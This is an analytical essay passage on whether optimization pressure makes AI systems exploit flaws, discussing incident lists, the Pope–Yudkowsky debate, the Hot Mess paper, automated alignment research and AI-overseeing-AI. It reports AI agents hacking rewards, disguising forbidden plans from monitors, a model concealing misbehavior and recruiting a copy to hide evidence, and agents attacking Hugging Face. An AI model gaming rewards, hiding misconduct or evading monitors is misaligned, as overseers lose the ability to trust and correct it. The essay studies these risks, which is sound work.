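People write up surprising failures more often than quiet successes, so a collection of incidents cannot show what share of unforeseen behavior is harmful. Some collections also have loose standards for inclusion. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), describes an experiment in which AI agents far outperformed human researchers on a safety problem. The agents also found ways to hack the reward, and the monitor, whose summary is AI-generated, listed the experiment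 as a possible incident or hazard. Anyone counting entries would record this as a failure, although the main result was useful and the researchers caught the cheating.

More careful lists have this problem too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information. METR compiled a list of 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their assignment, deceived their operators or both. These are much better documented than most anecdotes, but without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, we can't tell whether 44 is many or few. METR has asked for access that would settle this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*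 reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for how often similar incidents occurred.

Tests designed to find failures have a known number of trials, so a failure rate can be calculated, but that rate overstates how often failures occur in ordinary use. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers during the summer and says the results show what researchers find when they "actively look for" misalignment. Developers also influence what outsiders can publish, which can lead to underreporting. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. It changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that depended on nonpublic information.

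A failure that testers find and fix can support either side. A proponent of the argument can cite it as another gap that a search exploited, and a critic can cite it as evidence that people catch such gaps before they do damage. Which side it supports depends on how many failures the testers miss, and a list of the failures they caught doesn't show that. If testers have caught 19 failures, they missed one if they catch 95 percent of all failures, but another 19 if they catch only half.

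METR found the misconduct it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, which included cheating and concealing misbehavior, mostly reassuring. It thought more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too, because the model misbehaved so openly and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents that the company then shared. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. A fall in recorded failures would therefore be hard to interpret without an independent measure of how many the monitoring misses.

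## Are trained systems anything like worst-case adversaries?

Security designers often assume a *worst-case adversary*, an opponent who will find and use the most damaging flaw available. An optimizer looks for high scores rather than damage, so it can be as dangerous as an adversary or safer than a random choice, depending on how it scores disastrous options.

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the comparison with computer security makes AI look more dangerous than it is. He was responding to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had described human extinction from AI as nearly certain. Pope put the risk at around 5 percent. He argued that people who train AI systems don't face the kind of opponent that security designers face.

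### Pope's objection

A filter that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers learn what gets through and keep using it. Pope argues that a training method that gives an AI acceptable values 99 percent of the time doesn't become less effective in this way. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters step by step to improve its score. Gradient descent doesn't look for ways around the developers' method. Pope therefore considers a method that works 99 percent of the time to be very close to a full solution.

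Pope's 99 percent refers to the share of trained systems that have acceptable values. If instead every system had an objective that matched human values in 99 percent of situations, a strong search could still lead each of them to the other 1 percent.

Even on Pope's reading, each system has a 1 percent chance of failure, so if developers trained 100 systems independently, the chance that all of them came out well would be only 37 percent. Pope suggests training several systems and having them check one another. If three systems failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But if a shared cause, such as a mistake in the training data, accounted for half of the failures, that chance would rise to about 1 in 200.

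Pope also thinks neural networks are too unusual for intuitions from security to apply. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of a language model and lose little performance, or double a model's size without breaking it, whereas swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense. This is a fair point about fragility, but the examples show only that networks tolerate changes nobody chose for their harmful effects. The same networks can fail badly when a user searches for a prompt that breaks them.

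### Training is also a search

Matthew Gray, in a long reply to Pope, agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone. He described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the training examples. Designers therefore still need to ask which other programs would score well. In Gray's view, whether the resulting program is an adversary depends mostly on the scoring rule and the examples the designers choose.

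Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he points out that an adversary that might exist later can't interfere with the training that is supposed to prevent it. He wants designers to avoid creating hostile systems instead of looking for a method that could withstand any hostile intelligence. Yudkowsky wants this too, since his first line of defense is an AI that isn't searching for a way out. He thinks building such an AI is much harder than Pope does, so their disagreement is about how likely training is to produce an adversary.

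Pope thinks trained systems are unlikely to resemble worst-case adversaries. One reason is that training a system to score well on some measure almost never makes the system want a high score. A language model predicts text, but it doesn't try to make text easier to predict. He compares this to water, which flows downhill but doesn't dig out lake beds to go lower. Another reason is that developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which contains many examples of people acting on human values. Pope also cites research in which longer training on general text made a language model more likely to learn the appropriate rule from ambiguous examples instead of a shortcut.

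Pope's advice is to avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions. One reader asked whether this amounted to telling designers to use the true reward function, which they don't know how to write down. Pope had already said that this would be hard, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact behavior they don't know. He argued that the problem is familiar from ordinary reinforcement learning and doesn't require a completely new approach to AI.

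In Anthropic's later experiment with 80 exploitable training tasks, the trained model showed a strong tendency to try to satisfy graders, which counts against the claim that training almost never produces a system that pursues its score. But the developers had knowingly let the model earn rewards by cheating, so the result also fits Pope's advice.

A safeguard can also become less effective without an intelligent opponent. Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his test while evading its purpose, because he applied the same test to generation after generation. A developer who repeatedly trains a model against one safety check may similarly push the model to pass the check without becoming safer. Pope's argument is strongest when a developer uses a method once or keeps some checks out of training.

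### Which inputs does a system look for?

In 2023, Pope could say that attacks on chatbots came from users, not the chatbots themselves. ChatGPT usually followed OpenAI's rules in ordinary conversations. It broke them when users found clever prompts, but it didn't steer ordinary conversations toward those prompts.

Pope argues that having good values can't require resisting every possible input, because people can't do that. Extreme pain, hunger or exhaustion could make even a very moral person act badly. We don't conclude that everyone has bad values, partly because people try to avoid being tortured into acting against their morals. Pope thinks it matters whether a system steers toward or away from inputs that would undermine its values.

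Pope thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, already had a weak preference for steering away from attempts to manipulate it. He gave it a hypothetical hospital scenario involving an attempt to manipulate it through its cameras. In about 20 percent of runs, it replied that it couldn't control the cameras. In the others, it said it would turn them off about half the time and almost always said it would alert staff or security. Pope had to adjust the wording to get these answers, and what a model says it would do is weak evidence of what it would actually do.

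In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a model's strange behavior under jailbreaking prompts is little evidence of how a future superintelligence would behave, because there is no reason to expect its environment to supply adversarially selected inputs. But a system that plans also generates some of its own inputs, namely the possible plans it evaluates. If it searches widely for the plan it judges best, it may find plans that it overrates, even without an attacker.

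In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner based an argument about design on this. He opposed building agents that search for plans an evaluator will rate highly, whether the evaluator is a separate model or part of the agent. Every realistic evaluator makes mistakes, and a plan that exploits one can get a higher rating than any honest plan. The agent therefore has a reason to look for mistakes, and its designers would need an evaluator with no exploitable errors on any plan the agent could think of. Turner preferred agents that care about outcomes directly and use their judgment to bring them about.

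Suppose that two food bank managers each evaluate their own plans. One wants the highest possible rating from an inspector and can benefit from a gap in the inspection. The other wants people to have enough to eat, so a plan that would only impress the inspector doesn't appeal to her. If she learned that her own judgment was unreliable about some kind of plan, she would want to be careful with it, because misjudging a plan wouldn't help her feed people.

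The second manager can still choose a bad plan by accident. If she badly overrates one plan in 10,000, she is unlikely to come across such a plan among 20 but almost certain to come across one among 100,000. She can protect herself by sticking to plans she understands, but to do that she has to know roughly where her judgment fails. Under Turner's distinction, she has no incentive to exploit errors in her judgment, but a wide search still makes her more likely to run into them.

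It is also unclear which manager trained systems resemble more. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to learn how their evaluation worked, which is closer to what the first manager would do. No user had asked them to attack anyone, so Pope's observation about where attacks come from no longer holds for every system.

### Why assume the worst?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that there are several distinct reasons to assume the worst case and that people often confuse them. One is that something may be searching for flaws. Another, which applies even without an opponent, is that the worst case can be easier to reason about, especially when nobody knows which more favorable assumptions are realistic.

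These reasons support different conclusions. A flaw makes disaster more likely if an opponent is searching for one. But if a researcher assumes the worst only to get a well-defined problem, finding a flaw shows that the design lacks a guarantee, not that anything will go wrong. The theorems about catastrophic proxies that pass a test show only that a guarantee is missing.

The potential for severe harm is a further reason for caution. Someone would be right to refuse to board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing, but they should still expect it to land. Similarly, a developer may have good reason to prepare for a worst-case adversary while thinking the system probably isn't one.

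### Do AI systems fail consistently?

A worst-case adversary is dangerous partly because it keeps working toward the same goal. A system that made a different mistake every time would have trouble carrying out a harmful plan with many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which description fits AI models better.

They had models attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

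error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, while variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose that a system is supposed to produce the number 0, and its results average 3 with a standard deviation of 4. Its average squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which here is 16/25, or 64 percent. (For multiple-choice questions they used a version of this formula based on the probabilities that the model gives to each answer.)

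The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about risky behavior, such as whether a model would want to avoid being switched off. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both groups were about equally accurate.

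The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer stepping toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that added size helped the networks learn the right target more than it helped them follow a long path to it.

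Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, AI systems would be more like what Anderson and Needham call Murphy's computer, which fails by bad luck, than Satan's computer, which fails at moments an enemy chooses.

Several readers thought the evidence didn't support this conclusion. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objected that error-incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. If the system in the example above improved until its results averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 2, its error would fall from 25 to 5, with 1 from bias and 4 from variance. Both bias and variance would have fallen, but error-incoherence would have risen from 64 percent to 80 percent. A very capable system could therefore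 score as highly incoherent and still be good at achieving its goals.

RobertM also read the results on model size differently. He thought larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, disagreed because two of the paper's three main comparisons showed a clear increase in incoherence with size or judged intelligence. One of these was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organizations, so it is weak evidence about how AI systems work. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it to clarify that the measure covers only the relative share of variance. He still thought it would be better for a system's errors to be mostly random, since any goal it wasn't trained to pursue would then tend to differ between copies and over time.

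Another possible explanation for the link between long reasoning and random error is that it comes from the questions rather than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the link but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and need different remedies.

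Hägele and colleagues point out the limit of their results that matters most for the argument from optimization pressure. Bias can come from a model that fails to learn its training objective or from an objective that differs from what people want. Their tasks had known right answers, so they think the second kind of bias was negligible. They worry that when the objective is wrong, this second kind would come to dominate as models become more capable, because the other sources of error would shrink. Their results are therefore some evidence against the idea that a model develops a single hidden goal of its own, but hardly any against the claim that capable systems will exploit a flawed objective.

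Anthropic dates the research to the summer of 2025, so it also covers much weaker models than the agents in the 2026 incidents. Randomness gives less protection as models become more reliable. If a harmful plan takes 100 steps and each step goes right 99 percent of the time, the whole plan succeeds 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Developers are working hard to reduce errors on long tasks, which would also make long harmful plans more likely to succeed.

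### Most flaws go unexploited

Even where real attackers exist, computer security has turned out better than worst-case reasoning would suggest. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year although many have obvious weaknesses. They argue that someone who attacks people in large numbers has to make a profit across all of them, including those on whom the attack fails. The usual view, that a user is only as safe as their weakest point, leaves out this constraint.

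One of their examples is guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This would occasionally work, but learning the names of a million dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. If each name costs 5 dollars to discover, one name in 1,000 opens an account, and each opened account yields 1,000 dollars, an attacker who tries a million names spends 5 million dollars to steal 1 million. The flaw is real, but an attacker who exploited it systematically would lose money.

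*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* similarly distinguishes attacks that cost almost the same however many people they target from attacks that require work on each victim. The first kind can reach orders of magnitude more people. An attacker who uses the second kind has to find victims who are worth more than average, and has to be able to recognize them in advance. Many users with poor security are safe because nobody would gain enough by attacking them individually.

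This record is good evidence that a flaw isn't likely to be exploited just because it exists. It is less reassuring about AI, because the protection comes from the cost of searching. If software could find a dog's name for 10 cents, an attack using the same flaw would cost 100,000 dollars and make a profit of 900,000 dollars. Copies of one AI model also share their weaknesses, so a prompt or situation that breaks one copy may break millions without much extra work.

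Florêncio and Herley were also explaining losses that are spread over many people. A bank can absorb a small rate of fraud, and an average that includes millions of unharmed customers helps it predict future costs. But a single AI failure might be catastrophic. The economics of ordinary crime can't show how often causing that much damage would serve an AI system's objective, because that objective may have nothing to do with money.

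### Could evidence count against the argument?

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that one successful attack refutes the claim that a system is secure, but nothing can refute the claim that it is insecure, since an attack may always come later. Herley had used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, and a critic could still insist that someone would guess it eventually.

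As a result, new information can add precautions to the list but never remove them. Security advisers tell people to use a different strong password for every account. For 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, following this advice from memory would mean learning 4,525 random bits, equivalent to memorizing the first 1,362 decimal places of pi. A unique password is enough to stop one kind of attack from spreading between accounts, but Herley argues that it is a mistake to treat every sufficient measure as necessary.

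He also considers the more modest claim that a disaster *can* happen, rather than that it *will*. This doesn't help a forecaster estimate the probability of a disaster, because it means only that nobody has made one impossible.

Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol showed that years of safe operation can be weak evidence of security when nothing has been searching for a flaw. But if people who apply the security mindset to AI use this lesson to dismiss every safe year and every well-behaved model, no observation can count against their view.

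Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize has been accused of doing work that will destroy the world, make this charge against Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will develop preferences very different from human ones and eventually kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares have explained new evidence only after it appeared. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and don't demand to see the superintelligence itself before they will believe the argument.

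Millions of people use AI models every day in situations that the training data never covered, and the models are rarely if ever caught plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behavior is weak evidence about a model's motives, because developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same argument would apply to a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that is a bad explanation without specific evidence of a plot.

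The book's online appendix lists some evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users. Barnett and colleagues object that these are recognizably human kinds of bad behavior, so they don't show that AI systems have alien motives. A reader replied that motives don't need to be alien to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster. That is a good reply, and the argument from optimization pressure doesn't depend on alien motives.

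Another reader defended reasoning without direct evidence, arguing that some dangerous behavior may appear only in very capable systems. If so, its absence today is weak evidence against it, and a logical argument can still give us reason to worry. When researchers produce such behavior in an experiment, critics tend to call the experiment artificial. This defense supports the claim that a danger is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely the danger is. It also makes the theory harder to test if the required level of capability keeps rising.

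How much AI's safety record should count against a theory of AI risk depends on what the theory predicted. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent probability to a theory on which current AI systems have a 10 percent chance each year of causing an unmistakable disaster, and 50 percent to a theory that predicts no disasters. After five years without a disaster, the probability of the first theory should fall to 37 percent. But if the first theory predicts trouble only after AI systems pass some threshold, and they haven't passed it, its probability stays at 50 percent. That is reasonable if the theory's supporters named the threshold in advance, but suspicious if they moved it afterwards.

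Herley's remedy is to state when a precaution should make a visible difference, so that seeing no difference would count against it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) similarly suggests that security researchers should improve their claims by looking for counterexamples, as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos recommended for science and mathematics. Looking for counterexamples is harder with AI than with passwords, because researchers often can't agree on what counts as one. Pope describes a small experiment in which gradient descent produced a self-reinforcing pattern that exploited a flaw in the search. When someone later raised the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000, still far fewer than in a real network, the results were very different. People disagreed about what either version of the experiment meant for real systems.

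The argument from optimization pressure is easier to test than the prediction that everyone will die, because parts of it apply to systems that exist now. It predicts that true quality will often fall when developers optimize a flawed proxy hard enough, and that a model will exploit scoring mistakes more often when training rewards it for doing so. Experiments could have contradicted either prediction, but they have supported both. Barnett and colleagues themselves list reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, because it already happens. These experiments can't test the further claim that such errors will grow into severe and lasting damage. To make that claim testable, its supporters would have to specify which lesser harms should come first, in which systems and by when.

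## Do designers and defenders optimize just as hard?

Designers optimize too. They search for inputs that make a system misbehave, retrain it on the failures they find, and search again. Some of this work is now automatic. In March 2026, Anthropic described a method that searches for kinds of user requests that reliably make a model violate its intended character. Defenders can also discover protections that nobody expected, so the catch-all hypothesis includes unlisted ways for AI development to go well. If defenders search as effectively as AI systems do, the fourth premise of the argument from optimization pressure is false, and the argument gives a forecaster no reason to put most of her 15 percent on failure.

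The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky is suitably open to the idea that future AI systems will find some way to cause trouble, but not open enough to the idea that future researchers will find some way to prevent it. A critic who finds a flaw in today's version of a safety method has shown only that this version fails. To rule out the method, the critic would have to show that no change to its details will help. A secure design has to survive every attack, but designers can try many designs before choosing one.

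Christiano argues that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to come up with one, so people can use ideas from AI systems they couldn't have produced themselves. He expects AI to speed up safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He also points out that people are already trying to make AI safe, whereas an AI that is trying to cause trouble will exist only if people have already failed at a large part of the problem. There are also many possible solutions, and not all of them have to work. If five approaches each had an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 67 percent.

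He admits that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. He still thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and he doubts that any reward function would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent system to maximize. He also expects that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. His reply therefore gives more reason to think that defenders can find the flaws than that they will look hard enough.

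### Automated safety research

When Christiano wrote this, AI's contribution to safety research was mostly a forecast. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced several kinds of misbehavior in language models with minimal human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described a larger experiment, in which agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were asked to reduce ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents worked on small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

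Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read and build on one another's findings. The rules forbade copying behavior from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's ability to do math, answer general knowledge questions or follow instructions.

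They rated each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original score and a perfect one. Raising the share of honest answers from 60 to 80 percent, for example, would close half the gap. The best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, the retrained models beat the originals in almost every comparison.

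Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had published on the relevant failure and was given up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. But the humans never saw a test result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents made about 150 attempts per failure and kept the best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' result, and they don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

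The experiment is good evidence that automated defenders can reduce failures that people have already described and learned to measure. The argument from optimization pressure is about unknown failures. As Chen and colleagues point out, these have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Some serious failures may appear only when a system works for days at a time, so each attempt would take much longer than 30 minutes. The experiment also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

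### How many flaws can a defender afford to miss?

A simple model shows how thorough defenders have to be. Suppose that a system has k flaws and that the defender removes each with probability d. The system then finds each remaining flaw with probability a and uses any that it finds. A given flaw causes trouble only if the defender misses it and the system finds it, which has probability a(1 − d). If the flaws are independent, the chance that the system uses none of them is

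(1 − a(1 − d))^k.

The table gives the result for 20 flaws.

| Share of flaws the defender removes | No flaw used, if the system finds half of the rest | No flaw used, if it finds all of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 in a million | 0% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 1 in a million |
| 90% | 36% | 12% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

A defender who removes 90 percent of the flaws still leaves two on average, and the system will usually find at least one. Most of the benefit comes from removing the next 9 percent, because once 99 percent of the flaws are gone, there is usually none left for even a perfect search to find.

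Designers also don't know how many flaws there are. If there are 200 instead of 20, removing 99 percent of them gives only a 37 percent chance that the system uses none. But most flaws would not lead to grave and lasting damage, so the chance of avoiding failure is higher than the table suggests.

### Do both sides find the same flaws?

In the model, a flaw the defender misses is no easier or harder for the system to find than any other. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose the 20 flaws fall into two equal groups. The defender removes 99 percent of one group and 81 percent of the other, and the system finds 90 percent of one and 10 percent of the other, so the averages are still 90 percent for the defender and 50 percent for the system.

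| Which flaws the system finds easily | Chance that it uses none |
| --- | --- |
| The ones the defender also finds easily | 75% |
| No connection | 36% |
| The ones the defender tends to miss | 15% |

It helps if defenders and AI systems think alike, since the defenders will then usually find a flaw first. A defender who uses a copy of the system to look for flaws has some reason to expect this. But thinking alike is a weakness when defenders check one another's work. If one check removes 90 percent of the flaws and a second, independent check removes 90 percent of the rest, they remove 99 percent in total. The chance that the system uses none of the flaws then rises from 36 to 90 percent. If the second check misses the same flaws as the first, the chance stays at 36 percent.

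Flaws that defenders can't recognize limit how much protection more of the same effort can provide. If defenders can't recognize two of 20 flaws, and the system finds each of those two with probability 0.5, the chance that it finds neither is 25 percent, even if the defenders remove the other 18.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research is prone to this problem. Research agents share weights, training methods and data, so their mistakes tend to be correlated, though human researchers have shared biases too. Someone who treats ten results from these agents as independent evidence will be too confident that a system is safe, even if none of the individual results is wrong.

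The monitoring in the August experiment could have had such a blind spot. After each run, a monitor looked for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. This turned up 39 cheats among 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, while others had imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 methods became a reported result. But 39 is a minimum, because Opus 4.8 was checking agents based on Opus 4.8. The monitor would be least likely to notice a trick that the model didn't recognize as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. After an earlier experiment in which automated researchers also hacked their reward, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from having ideas to designing good tests.

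### Who gets to try again?

In the model, the defender finishes before the system starts, so the system has the last move. Attackers who know how a defense works and adapt to it often succeed where earlier attacks failed. But moving first also has advantages, because designers choose the training data and can run a system thousands of times in simulation, restarting it from the same point with one detail changed. Christiano compares training to animal breeding. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, they would quite likely have been friendly and obedient across the present range of human behavior, although breeding might fail at levels of ability far beyond that range.

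The number of tries affects both sides. A system that finds a given flaw half the time in one attempt will find it 99.9 percent of the time in ten independent attempts, which moves it from the middle column of the first table to the last. If each round of testing by defenders removes half of the remaining flaws, three rounds remove 88 percent and seven remove 99 percent. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first try that matters, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. How many rounds they get depends on how quickly AI improves. Plans that rely on AI for defense need time at the stage when a system can do research on its own but isn't yet much more capable than people, and *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that it would be hard to stop there.

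Much also depends on whether people can undo the damage. Suppose that only a fraction f of the flaws a system uses lead to failure, and that people notice and repair the damage from the rest. The chance of avoiding failure is then (1 − f·a(1 − d))^k. With 20 flaws, a = 0.5, d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this is 90 percent, the same as when the defender removes 99 percent of the flaws and every flaw used leads to failure. Making nine out of ten accidents survivable therefore helps as much as finding nine out of ten of the flaws that testing missed. This benefit disappears if the system can use a flaw to prevent any repair.

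Finally, fixing the failures that a test detects leaves the ones it misses, so running the same test again adds no assurance. Retraining can also hide a flaw from the test instead of removing it, an instance of Goodhart's law, and the designers would see the same results either way. If one fix in 20 only hides the flaw, the share of flaws that defenders remove falls from 90 to 85.5 percent, and the chance that the system uses none of the flaws falls from 36 to 22 percent.

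### What happens as both sides search harder?

Better AI will help both attackers and defenders find flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked which side gains when both invest more. One of their cases is the search for zero days, software vulnerabilities that the developers and users don't know about. If a program has N vulnerabilities and the two sides independently find A and D of them, the attacker expects to end up with

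A × (N − D)/N

that the defender has not found. This is the average number of flaws used in the earlier model, k·a(1 − d), in different notation. The table shows what happens to a system with 20 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws used | Chance that none is used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 15% |
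| 50% | 5 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 15% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker new opportunities. With enough effort, the defender finds nearly every flaw and those opportunities disappear. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can concentrate on gaps in a thin defensive line but has no gaps to target when the line is strong everywhere. If AI safety works like this, progress in finding flaws could make things considerably worse before it makes them better. Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that both sides may find the same vulnerabilities more often with automated tools than with human searchers, which would favor the defender.

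The pattern holds only if the defender can cover almost everything, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think is unlikely in missile defense. Suppose each interceptor stops its target 90 percent of the time and every missile that gets through hits the ship. If the attacker fires ten missiles and the defender fires ten interceptors, one missile hits on average. If each side fires 100, ten hit. Further increases on both sides keep favoring the attacker, because the interceptors would get in one another's way before there were enough to cover the sky.

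AI safety would resemble missile defense if every unforeseen state needed its own repair, since there are far too many to cover, and the software case if one repair could fix a whole family of them. The August experiment gives some support to the software comparison, because methods developed on three to five benchmarks also worked on one the agents had never seen. But when the agents improved their score on just one benchmark, the results did not generalize.

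Software defenders can also close a vulnerability once they find it, whereas retraining may only make a failure rarer. And developers keep releasing new AI systems, which may have new flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than developers add them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model has one round of investment. They suspect that several rounds would not usually change the pattern, but did not examine this in depth.

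### Can one AI keep another in check?

Much of the hope for stronger defense depends on using AI against AI. In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares this to asking Godzilla "to prevent Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Japan". His targets are proposals to have one AI oversee another, have two AIs debate, or have a partly trustworthy AI help design its successor. He argues that something unexpected always goes wrong and that these plans leave people no way to recover. People need an AI overseer because they can't detect the relevant problems themselves, so they won't notice if the overseer misses one. For this reason, he isn't reassured when a plan's supporters can answer every problem anyone has raised.

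One reader replied that engineers routinely build reliable machines from unreliable parts. His company, for example, sells storage products that use software to detect and correct hardware errors, and this works well. Wentworth answered that error correction rests on a very well-understood theory of information, and that he would be much more optimistic about AI oversight if it had an equally solid theory. He also expects the failures of many AI overseers to be highly correlated, because a change in how the supervised system thinks could confuse them all at once.

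The same reader suggested an overseer whose only power is to switch the other system off. If it misses a problem, people are no worse off than without it. If a system has a 10 percent chance of going wrong and the overseer catches half of those cases, the risk falls to 5 percent. This is a good answer to the worry about two monsters instead of one. But the reader concedes that people might rely on the overseer too much. If its presence led a developer to deploy a system with a 25 percent chance of going wrong, the risk would be 12.5 percent, higher than the 10 percent from the safer system with no overseer. He also concedes that retraining a system after each shutdown could teach it to evade the overseer.

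Another reader argued that people benefit when more powerful parties, such as companies and politicians, compete for their approval, and that people could play AI systems off against one another in the same way. Wentworth thinks this would stop working once the systems were so powerful that human support made little difference to which of them won.

In his replies, Wentworth narrows the objection mainly to relying on one AI to save people from another as the primary mechanism of alignment. He doesn't object in the same way to AI research assistants, because a human stays involved and can catch mistakes. The agents that improved small models in the August experiment were fairly close to research assistants, since people had chosen the benchmarks and could read a description of every method.

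Chen and colleagues came closer to the kind of plan Wentworth criticizes when they had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65 percent of the safety gap on an automated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. This is impressive for so little data, but the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so any other kind of failure in the early version could have survived the training without affecting the score.

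## If a forecaster's model is wrong, which way does the error run?

A forecaster can be surprised because an AI system or a designer finds something new, or because she misunderstood the problem from the start. Yudkowsky discussed the second kind of surprise in the 2023 podcast interview that prompted Pope's objections. When a host asked what a good outcome would look like, he said it would look like him being wrong. He was certain he was wrong about something, but he doubted that the mistake would make the problem easier. People building their first rocket will get something wrong, he said, but it would be surprising if their mistake sent the rocket "twice as high on half the fuel" and made it easier to steer than they had feared.

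If this is right, a forecaster has a reason to expect failure under the catch-all hypothesis even if she makes no claim about optimizers. She only has to accept that her understanding is flawed and that such flaws usually do harm.

### Pope's answer

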